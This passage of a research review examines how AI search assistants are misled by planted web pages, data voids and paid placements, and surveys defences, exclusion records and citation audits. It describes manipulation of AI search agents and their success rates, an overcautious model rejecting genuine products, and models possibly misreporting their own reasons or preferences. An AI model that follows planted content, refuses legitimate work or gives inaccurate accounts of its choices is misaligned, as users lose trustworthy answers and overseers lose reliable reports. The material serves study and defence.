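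Ten cases are too few to estimate how often Sonnet rejects real products. It never denied that a product was real in three clean cases about another AI agent or in eight about ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. The denials also stopped when the researchers lowered the stakes of four of the tasks so that the add-on only read information, for example reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Sonnet still gave no useful answer in three of the four. If the researchers had tested only with planted pages, they would have counted all of Sonnet's refusals as successes.

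### Why studies disagree about rank and repetition

Xiao and Yu found that the order of results affected most models' answers, but Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rank. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting findings.

| Experiment | Models | What the model could do | Effect of rank | Effect of repeating one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu | Ten | Make three tool calls and choose what to open | Large | Not tested |
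| Shah and Ozgur | Six from OpenAI | Search almost freely and choose what to open | Tested first place only | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | Search freely, with page text usually included in the results | None detected | Little or none |
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 open-weight models | Choose between two facts without searching | Averaged out | Large |

The studies most likely disagree about rank because position affects which pages a model opens. Gemini-3-Flash usually received the text of the pages along with the search results, so a page in tenth place was about as easy to read as one in first. Xiao and Yu's order effect also nearly disappeared when they pasted all the text into the prompt. But Chen and colleagues tested rank on only one model, the one that planted pages fooled most often, and a more careful model might respond differently. Running the same questions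 on one model, with and without the page text in the results, would show whether this explanation is right.

The findings on repetition probably differ because the studies used different tasks. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two rival facts with no other information, whereas Gemini-3-Flash had at least seven genuine results to compare with the planted ones and could recommend something else. The conflicting results for Llama 3.2 3B also suggest that when a model judges a single claim, the apparent number of sources matters more than the number of copies.

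### When most of the evidence is bad

In the experiments so far, the models could still find good evidence. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) took it away in *DeepStress* by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each query. They controlled what share of the documents looked trustworthy, what share were relevant and what share were true, varying one of these at a time between 0%, 50% and 100%. The 12 systems they tested were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six small open systems.

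When no good evidence is available, the best response is often not to answer. The researchers therefore scored each run as follows:

- correct answer = 1
- no answer, because the system abstained or used up its 100 searches = 1 − ρ
- wrong or unreadable answer = 0

Here ρ is the share of documents that looked trustworthy, multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were true. If all the documents look trustworthy and are relevant but half are false, ρ is 0.5 and abstaining earns half a point. If all are false, ρ is 0 and abstaining earns a full point.

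The table compares fully good evidence with evidence that fails completely on one of the three measures, averaged across the three.

| System | Correct, good evidence | Correct, bad evidence | Wrong or unreadable, bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63% | 27% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71% | 41% | 10% |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 35% | 63% |
| AutoRefine | 67% | 28% | 72% |

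The small open system Search-R1 was more accurate than GPT-5-mini at high effort in both conditions. But when the evidence was bad, Search-R1 usually gave a wrong answer, while GPT-5-mini almost never did. GPT-5-mini's caution also meant that, even with good evidence, it used up its 100 searches without answering in 32% of runs, so a user would often have waited a long time for nothing.

False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small system trained to search scientific papers, declined to answer in 38.0% of runs when every document was off topic, but in only 15.2% when every document was on topic but false.

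Several open systems also ignored obvious signs that a source was unreliable. Search-R1 answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly whether the documents seemed to come from reputable sites or from known fake-news sites. This did no harm in the test because the documents attributed to fake-news sites were true, but it would be dangerous on the real web.

Prior knowledge gave the models some protection. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are much more obscure, accuracy fell almost to zero for all the systems. False pages should therefore be most likely to mislead a model on subjects it knows nothing about.

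### False pages in real products

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information. To see how real products handle one, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 harmless false claims and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The relevant page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. Pages on a long-established website appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on the least visible new sites never appeared. Only 26.8% of the answers that used a page's content included a warning or expressed doubt.

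**The made-up concept.** In October, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that four English-language search tools had cited a concept that didn't exist. The primary report appears to be *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers posted articles about the concept on nine publishing sites, and eight of ten AI search products cited one within seven days. The eight included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Grok.

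The made-up concept was the easiest case, because no other pages about it existed. When Liu and colleagues posted an opinion on a widely discussed subject, only three of the ten assistants cited it. Three also cited pages about an invented product. Assistants didn't always repeat what they cited. Once an assistant had started citing the articles on the made-up concept, an average of 62.9% of its answers cited them, but only 32.2% repeated one of the invented details.

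The check for independence failed here because all nine articles traced back to the same evidence. The assistants also could not easily tell who wrote the articles. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. An assistant can therefore tell little about who wrote a post from a well-known platform's name, and should rate the person who posted the article rather than the site that hosts it.

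Repetition can help a false claim earlier, by getting it into the candidate pool. When Liu and colleagues published 20 articles about an invented topic on one site, the ten products cited them 128 times, compared with 24 times for a topic with one article. Each article count was tested with a different topic, so the topics may explain part of the difference. Removing a false page may not immediately stop assistants from citing it. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, was still citing the articles on the made-up concept four days after the researchers deleted them.

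Companies already sell this kind of placement. For $14, a vendor published 13 posts about another invented topic, and Doubao cited one of them within an hour. That was a single purchase, so it can't show how often such services work.

In November 2026 The Verge reported a test by Podqi, which sells brand protection and so benefits when retailers worry about fake shops. Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. The test covered 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites, including some that impersonated real retailers and some that sold knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

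Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper. The main failure was in identifying who ran the site, since impostors lie about that on their pages, and the second was in not warning shoppers. Errors were most common on questions about smaller brands and regional websites, probably because fewer genuine pages compete for those searches. Podqi chose the questions, so its percentages may not reflect ordinary shopping.

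TechSpot's *PSA* describes a similar finding in June by Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that scammers are using AI to build the fake shops. The mistake costs more when an assistant can also pay. Manic's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it.

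In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published a page on his own website falsely ranking himself as a champion hot-dog eater, to show how easily people can fool AI tools. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. The assistants didn't account for what the source had to gain. The only evidence for the title was Germain's own word, and a search for other coverage of the contest would have found nothing. An assistant that couldn't confirm the title should have said that it came from Germain's own website.

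### Defences and their measured effects

The easiest defence to add is a better prompt. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine their sources, compare them with others and watch for hidden instructions. They also ran the same models in OpenClaw with its default settings. The table shows how often the planted recommendations succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
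|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but many attacks still succeeded. OpenClaw helped two of them but made Gemini-3-Flash slightly worse overall, and raised its failure rate against a single fake authority by 31.8 percentage points. Developers therefore need to test a defence on the model and software they plan to release. A general instruction to be sceptical may do very little. Shah and Ozgur gave GPT-5 such an instruction, and its accuracy still fell to 18.2%.

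Users who phrase a question sceptically do little to keep false pages out of the answer, but they are more likely to get a warning. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, planted pages appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the answers that used a planted page's content, 41% of those to sceptical questions expressed some doubt, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions.

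Choosing a more resistant model made the largest difference in SearchGEO, but Guerra and colleagues found no clear difference between the three products they tested. SearchGEO counted only answers that recommended the page, while Guerra and colleagues counted any answer in which it appeared, even with a warning. Their tests also used data voids, where the products had few other pages to use. A resistant model probably helps most when good evidence is available.

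Asking a model to review its own answer is a weak defence. In SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1 after a successful attack, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack gave them 0.30. When the attack failed, the scores were 0.80 and 0.75. A separate reviewer could therefore flag some bad answers before users see them, though nobody has measured how many good answers it would also flag.

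Because agreement between apparently separate sources was so persuasive, checking for shared origins should help more than another warning. The copy filter that Metales and colleagues built greatly reduced the number of false claims phi4 accepted, but it can't catch pages that one person writes separately to look independent. Liu and colleagues suggest also looking for bursts of new posts, accounts that suddenly change subject and citations concentrated on a few sites. They haven't tested these ideas, and a real news event can also cause a burst of posts.

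Any defence can also make an assistant reject more genuine sources. Suppose 20 of 1,000 shopping questions bring up planted pages. A model with Gemini-3-Flash's failure rate would recommend about six bad products. Suppose a more suspicious model recommends none, but wrongly rejects a genuine product in 2% of the other 980 questions, or about 20 times. (The 20 questions and the 2% are invented.) The suspicious model is better only if a bad recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. It probably does when the user is about to enter card details on an unfamiliar site, but probably doesn't when they only want to know whether a product exists.

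## Telling the user what was left out

When an overly suspicious assistant rejects a genuine product or a sound study, users can easily miss the error because the citations cover only the pages the assistant chose to mention. An exclusion record lists what the assistant found but did not use, with the reason for each omission.

The pages that could bear on an answer fall into five groups. Most of these examples come from the search on the herbal extract.

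| Group | Example | What the user should know |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The trial on page 2 | The user can open it and check |
| Opened but not cited | The AI-written page | It may still have influenced the answer |
| Found but not opened | A shop page whose snippet repeats the press release | The assistant judged it from a title and a few lines |
| Blocked by a rule | A patient forum on the operator's blocklist | The model never had a chance to judge it |
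| Never reachable | A trial that nobody published | No list can name it |

An assistant may fetch a page but not cite it for reasons unrelated to the page's credibility. Search Engine Land describes a small sample of commercial questions for which ChatGPT often fetched both Reddit and YouTube but cited only Reddit. The analyst's explanation was that Reddit threads expose their text, while YouTube results often provide only a video's metadata. A user who saw only the citations might conclude that ChatGPT had judged YouTube unreliable.

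An assistant can name every page in the first three groups. It can name a blocked page only if the search returned the page before the rule removed it. For the last group, it can only describe the limits of the search, such as which languages the search used and which sites failed to load.

### How systematic reviews report exclusions

Medical researchers already have a standard way to report what they left out. PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses, is a checklist for authors of systematic reviews. It includes a flow diagram that accounts for every record from the first search to the final analysis. In the 2020 version, reviewers report:

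1. how many records they found, and how many they removed before screening, for example as duplicates
2. how many titles and abstracts they screened, and how many they excluded
3. how many full reports they looked for, and how many they couldn't obtain
4. how many reports they assessed in full, and how many they excluded for each reason
5. how many studies they included

In the third step, reviewers separate reports they couldn't get from reports they rejected. A research assistant's citation list never makes this distinction. Reviewers have to give reasons only for reports they assessed in full, so a team that finds 5,000 records doesn't have to write 5,000 explanations. An assistant could follow the same rule by giving a count of the pages it never opened and a reason for each page it opened and dropped.

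Under another item on the checklist, reviewers should cite studies that might seem to qualify but were excluded, and explain why. This is probably the most useful item for an assistant to copy, because users are most likely to be misled when a page they would expect to see is missing.

Under PRISMA, reviewers who use automation tools should report how many records were excluded by the tools and how many by people. In 2025 Holst and colleagues proposed PRISMA-trAIce, an extension with more detailed reporting for reviewers who use AI. It covers which tools they used, at which stages and how people checked the results. The proposal is for researchers who publish reviews, so it places no duty on the developer of an AI research assistant.

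### An exclusion record for the herbal extract

The ten pages about the extract would produce this flow:

- 10 pages found
- 4 pages that repeat another page's evidence (page 3 and three of the four press release pages), leaving 6 evidence roots
- 2 roots excluded, one for a retraction and one for having no evidence
- 4 roots used, two of them discounted

Six is the maximum number of roots, because some of them may overlap. The full record might look like this.

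| Pages | Evidence root | Use | Reason | If the assistant had treated it differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator's notice | Full | The agency decides which products to approve | Without it, the answer wouldn't warn that no seller has approval |
| 2, 3 | Trial in 90 patients | Full, counted once | Original evidence that still stands; page 3 only reports it | Without it, the answer would have no sound evidence of any effect |
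| 4–7 | Manufacturer's press release | Discounted, counted once | The manufacturer profits if readers believe it | At full weight, the answer would suggest that a large fall is likely |
| 8 | Forum posts | Discounted | The posters felt dizzy but can't establish the cause | At full weight, the answer would list dizziness and fainting as established side effects |
| 9 | Retracted trial | Excluded | The journal has withdrawn it | If restored, the answer would say that two trials disagree about the size of the fall |
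| 10 | Unknown | Excluded | It has no references or evidence of its own | If restored, the answer would gain one more page in favour but no new evidence |

The last column helps the user decide which judgements to question. A user who thinks the assistant was too hard on page 10 doesn't need to pursue it, because restoring the page would change almost nothing, but any doubts about the retraction should be looked into, because the size of the effect depends on it. The record should mark these entries as predictions unless the assistant has rerun the question with the page restored.

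The record should also state the limits of the search, such as "English only, one search engine, one journal site blocked access". Otherwise, the user might think that ten pages were all there was.

Most users need much less than the full table. The assistant could link to the table and state the most important omission in the answer itself: "I left out a trial that found a large fall in blood pressure because the journal has retracted it." That would help anyone who later sees the same trial cited on a shop's website.

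### What current tools disclose

Developers can already get much of the information they need for an exclusion record. OpenAI's search tool lists every URL a model consulted and, for reasoning models, reports searching and opening a page as separate actions. A developer can therefore tell which pages the model cited, which it opened but didn't cite, and which it found but didn't open.

Anthropic doesn't provide one combined list, but its search tool returns the address, title and age of each result separately from the citations. The text of each result is encrypted, so the developer can't read everything Claude received. When Claude filters the results with code, the developer can choose to drop the raw results from the response, but that would remove the easiest way to see what the search found.

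xAI's *Citations* describes the most open default. Grok's tools always return every address that the agent encountered, including pages it examined and judged not relevant enough. Google's guide to search with Gemini describes how to see the search queries and the cited pages, but no way to list the results that Gemini didn't cite.

None of these four guides describes a field for recording why a page was left out. OpenAI and Anthropic both require developers to show users clickable citations, but neither guide requires them to show uncited pages.

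Ordinary users get less information about what was left out. OpenAI says the Sources button in ChatGPT opens a panel of "cited sources and other relevant links". Users can't tell from that label whether the list is complete or which of the other links ChatGPT opened. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the button sometimes appeared inside a three-dot menu, which adds a click.

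ChatGPT's slower research mode discloses more. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a section for the sources used and an activity history that shows how the research progressed. A patient user might find a dropped page in that history, but OpenAI doesn't promise an explanation of why ChatGPT dropped it.

### What the law requires

The most relevant law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", one of the law's strictest categories, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

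They list the new duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reporting. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* adds that OpenAI will have to be more open about the design of its algorithms, and that fines can reach 6% of a company's annual global turnover.

These duties don't apply yet. OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), and the law firm Slaughter and May gives the deadline as January 2027.

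None of the listed duties would require OpenAI to tell a user which pages it left out of a particular answer. They mostly concern how the service works as a whole. If OpenAI or the Commission decides that source selection is a serious risk, the risk assessments and audits could cover it, and records of excluded sources would then be useful evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins its supervision.

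### Whether people use source displays

An exclusion record would help users directly only if they looked at it. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four ways of displaying sources on 372 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from an AI model that searched the web. The displays were:

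- a list that stayed hidden until the participant opened it
- a card that appeared when the pointer rested on a citation
- a list at the foot of each answer
- a sidebar with each source next to the sentence that cited it

Participants skimmed the sources, but in every group they clicked through to a full source less than once per round of conversation. The average time spent reading sources ranged from 23 seconds with the pop-up cards to 69 seconds with the hidden list, in a study that took a median of about 23 minutes. Participants had to cite at least four sources, so people with an ordinary question would probably read even less.

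The display had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system or how transparent they found it. It did affect their essays, which a language model graded for critical thinking. The sidebar group did worse than the hidden-list group when the AI's answers contained few citations and better when they contained many:

estimated difference in overall score = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations.

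The difference between the two groups would disappear at about 18 citations, a rough figure because the published coefficients are rounded. Participants saw about 26 on average. The researchers assigned the displays at random, but not the number of citations, which also depended on what people asked. The number may therefore not have caused the difference.

All four groups saw sources, so the results can't show whether displaying sources is better than hiding them. The displays also contained only sources that the answers cited.

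In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel showing readers how many of a text's claims had been verified. Each of 81 people rated three short AI-written texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the panel, with a count such as "5/5" and a list of sources. Some of the texts were false, including one about an invented Chinese dynasty.

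| What readers saw | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers couldn't tell the true texts from the false ones. The panel helped a lot, but the researchers had set it by hand so that it was always right. They also didn't pair every topic with every label, and the only false text shown with the panel was about matcha tea, so part of the difference may come from the topic.

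The researchers also built a working version of the score and tested it separately. It searches the web for each claim in a text and adds up the support:

- support for a claim = the sum, over the websites found, of reputation × match³
- score = (1 − inconsistency) × tanh((the sum, over all claims, of support^1.2) ÷ 5)

Reputation is 1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. Match is the share of the claim's key names that appear in the search snippet. Inconsistency is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers the model gives to the same question. The tanh function keeps the score below 1.

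On 200 answers from a small model, this score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without the consistency check, it did so 47% of the time. A real panel built this way would therefore be far less useful than the one in the experiment.

Copies of a single source can also raise the score as if they were independent evidence. Suppose a text's only claim is that the herbal extract greatly lowers blood pressure, and the search finds three copies of the press release on ordinary websites. If all three match fully and the model's answers are consistent, support is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.31. A claim that rests on one sound trial, found on a government site, has support of 1 and a score of about 0.20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score needs checks for duplicated evidence.

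### Objections to exclusion records

The findings on clicks support the objection that few people will read an exclusion record. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a complete record of an average GPT-5.4 Thinking run would have listed about 66 uncited pages. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that most people consider mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. That paper is about the data that companies use to train AI, but exclusion records could easily have the same problem.

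A record of what was left out can still be worth keeping even if only a few people read it. A tiny minority of users spotted Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, and xAI then removed it for everyone. Specialists may also want the detail. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers work with AI literature tools and found that opaque retrieval made it hard to tell where information came from. The researchers had to find their own ways to compensate, which added to their mental effort.

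A record could also create trust that the assistant hasn't earned. A long table of rejected pages looks rigorous even if the assistant rejected them for bad reasons. The panel experiment shows how strongly people can respond to a sign of verification, but nobody in it saw a false text with a favourable panel. A sensible test would include some deliberately bad exclusions in the record, to see whether readers notice them or just trust the answer more.

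The wording of a reason matters too. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may confuse "unverified" with "untrue", which would be unfair to oral histories and to languages with little material online. The record should therefore describe page 10 as having no evidence, without implying that its claims are false.

Manipulators could use the records to improve their pages. A seller who learned that an assistant had dropped a page for copying a press release could pay somebody to rewrite it. But sellers can already learn a lot by asking an assistant the same question repeatedly. *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, a search-marketing blog post, reports that the data behind ChatGPT's answers now lists the runner-up pages for each cited claim, and treats this as useful to site owners. Marketers who study that data may know more about ChatGPT's omissions than ordinary users.

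A developer can reduce the risk by giving a general reason, such as "appears to be coordinated promotion", without listing the signals that revealed it. An honest publisher would find a general reason harder to challenge, so the developer should keep the details for auditors and appeals. A manufacturer could do little with most of the reasons in the herbal extract's record, such as its financial interest in its own product.

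The most serious objection, which also applies to audit trails, is that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, much as GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to misreport its own preferences. A model might exclude a forum thread because of its web address and then write that the posts lacked medical evidence. The user would see a sensible reason and could not tell that the model had never considered the posts.

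### Why software should keep the log

Models are also unreliable on simple facts about their searches. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a project that tests developer tools, found that a small OpenAI search model often reported more sources than it had cited. The finding comes from only a few runs of a model that OpenAI has since retired, but the software running the search can keep count, so there is no need to rely on the model for the number.

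The software should write the log as the run proceeds, because some of the information may be gone by the end. Pages change, search results vary between runs, and a long run may discard early material to make room for more. For each run, the log should contain:

- every query, with the search tool and the time
- every result, including those the assistant never opened
- every page it opened or failed to open, with a saved copy of the text
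- every page that a rule removed, with the rule
- the text that reached the model writing the answer
- the final citations

The fifth entry matters when one model reads pages and another writes the answer, because a page may count as opened even though the second model never received the part about dizziness.

When the software itself excludes a source, it can record the true reason. For example, if it removes a page because a database lists it as retracted, the retraction is the actual cause. When a model makes the decision, the software can only save the model's explanation. It should request that explanation before the model writes the answer, so that the finished conclusion can't shape it, and label it as the model's own account. A tester would still have to run experiments to check whether the explanation is accurate.

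The log should also include any instructions about sources that the developer or operator gave the model. Grok 4, for example, was instructed to assume media bias, and it could have left this out of a log it wrote itself. Software could copy the instruction from the prompt automatically.

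## Auditing the sources that assistants cite

A developer can check an assistant's work against a full log, but outside auditors usually have only the answer and its citations. They can ask four questions about each citation:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support the sentence that cites it?
3. Is it a good source for that claim?
4. Did the assistant pass over a better source?

An answer that accurately repeats the herbal extract manufacturer's promise and links to page 4 would pass the first two tests but fail the other two, because page 4 is a reworded press release and the same search also returned a trial.

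### Whether the page supports the claim

Broken links are now rare, but unsupported claims are common. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports, with three checks on each citation. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
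| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a claim failed if the cited page didn't mention it, so a true statement with the wrong link would fail. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, though it may have been for only some of them. The real support rates could be higher.

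In a further test, they raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and were on topic. The researchers think models attribute information to the wrong page more often as they read more pages. Longer reports with fewer citations per sentence could also explain some of the fall, because of how the researchers matched sentences to links.

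The paper reports using 130 questions, but the sample may be smaller. Some of its success rates for producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but would fit 30.

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, measured support in more detail. They put 303 questions to AI search and research products through the public websites, and their results describe those products as of 27 August 2025. Their eight measures cover:

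- the answer: whether it is one-sided, whether it is overconfident, and how much of it is relevant
- the sources: how many the answer never cites, how many statements none of them supports, and how many are necessary
- the citations: their accuracy and their thoroughness

The last two measures use two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it.

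- citation accuracy = citations to a source that supports the statement ÷ all citations
- citation thoroughness = citations to a source that supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a statement

In one example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The answer has ten supporting pairs, so its thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

With GPT-5, ChatGPT's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. For GPT-5's ordinary web search, the figures were 31.4% and 58.9%. Perplexity's deep research mode had the highest share of unsupported relevant statements, at 97.5%, which is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%. An average answer had about seven relevant statements and six citations, of which roughly three or four were accurate. For both figures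 to be right, the accurate citations would have to belong mostly to statements that the grader considered irrelevant.

If two sources support the same statements, the measure of necessary sources counts only one as necessary. That is right for two copies of a press release, but it would also penalise an answer for citing a second, independent trial. Checking whether both sources rely on the same underlying evidence would distinguish the two cases.

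### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews are unsupported. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the pages that its overview cited. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

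The 11% is the share of claims counted as unsupported by the cited pages, not the share that were wrong. The researchers couldn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it. About half of the searches were about sport, so the overall figure is weak evidence about medical questions.

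For health searches, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied the same product in September and estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the health statements that cited them. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues had 3,481, from health questions that averaged 44 words.
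- Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page cited for that particular statement.
- Xu and colleagues checked single facts. Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements, which can fail because of one detail.
- The studies used different AI graders and took place about five months apart.

An unsupported rate therefore means little without the rules behind it, and a league table that combined rates from different audits would be worthless.

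Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether well-supported answers were more accurate. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between how well an overview was supported and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with citations, at 40.4% and 39.2% of the available points. One possible reason is that the model that wrote the overviews relies largely on its training and adds links afterwards. If so, repairing the citations would make answers easier to check but not more accurate.

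### Whether the source is any good

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the pages themselves. In February they published scores for 3,996 sources from eight language models, three AI search tools and Google. The 100 questions covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, multi-step research and everyday questions from Quora. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the site's reputation and a clear layout. The overall score gives extra weight to the three criteria about content:

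score = 100 × (1.5 × the sum of relevance, accuracy and neutrality + the sum of the other five) ÷ 47.5.

GPT-5 scored 89.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, and Google's ordinary search results came seventh overall at 79.9. Apart from GPT-5, the assistants didn't choose much better pages than a search engine.

As with NewsGuard's total, a page can get a high overall score despite the failure that matters most. A page with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 100 × (1.5 × 11 + 25) ÷ 47.5, or 87.4, which is higher than the average for every system except GPT-5.

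Jin and colleagues then compared better search with better reasoning. They gave two search tools, Tavily and Gensee, to two DeepSeek models, one of which reasons before answering. They concluded that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The scores they published for this experiment don't match the formula for their main results, so the table gives both the published scores and the scores calculated with that formula.

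| Model and search tool | Published score | Score using the main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| Without reasoning, Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning, Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| With reasoning, Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |

The conclusion that search matters more than reasoning rests on a lead of 0.2 points, which the main formula reverses. Adding either better search or reasoning to the weakest combination improved it by about six points, and adding both did slightly worse than adding one. Gensee, the search tool, also does some reasoning, so the experiment didn't cleanly separate search from reasoning. One researcher works for the company that makes Gensee. The experiment is decent evidence that a better search tool helps a simple model find better pages, but not that search matters more than reasoning.

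Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from five topics that attract misinformation in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics. The paper's 2025 preprint adds that Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but when an answer did cite one, about 60% of its factual content rested on such sources. Counting bad links alone would have greatly understated how much those answers relied on them.

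Many audits rate whole websites because rating pages is slow. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings, and it covered only 60% of the pages that overviews cited and 49% of the ordinary search results. A site score also treats a careful article and a careless one in the same newspaper as equals. The choice of ratings can matter too. The overviews' sources scored higher than the full first page of Google results on three of the four sets that Xu and colleagues tried, and there was no clear difference on the fourth.

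Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages using six criteria from two established checklists for health websites. The criteria include a named author, references, dates and a disclosure of interests. These are mostly signs of openness, and the retracted trial on page 9 would probably score well on them. The pages' checklist scores were only weakly correlated with how well the overviews citing them did on the physicians' criteria (−0.05 for one checklist and 0.10 for the other).

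### Whether the assistant passed over something better

A score for cited pages can't show whether the assistant chose well. If every page on a subject is poor, the best possible choice will score badly. If the search returned ten excellent pages, an assistant can score well while ignoring the only one that answers the question. Auditors need to score the rejected pages too, but Jin and colleagues left out any page that a model visited without citing.

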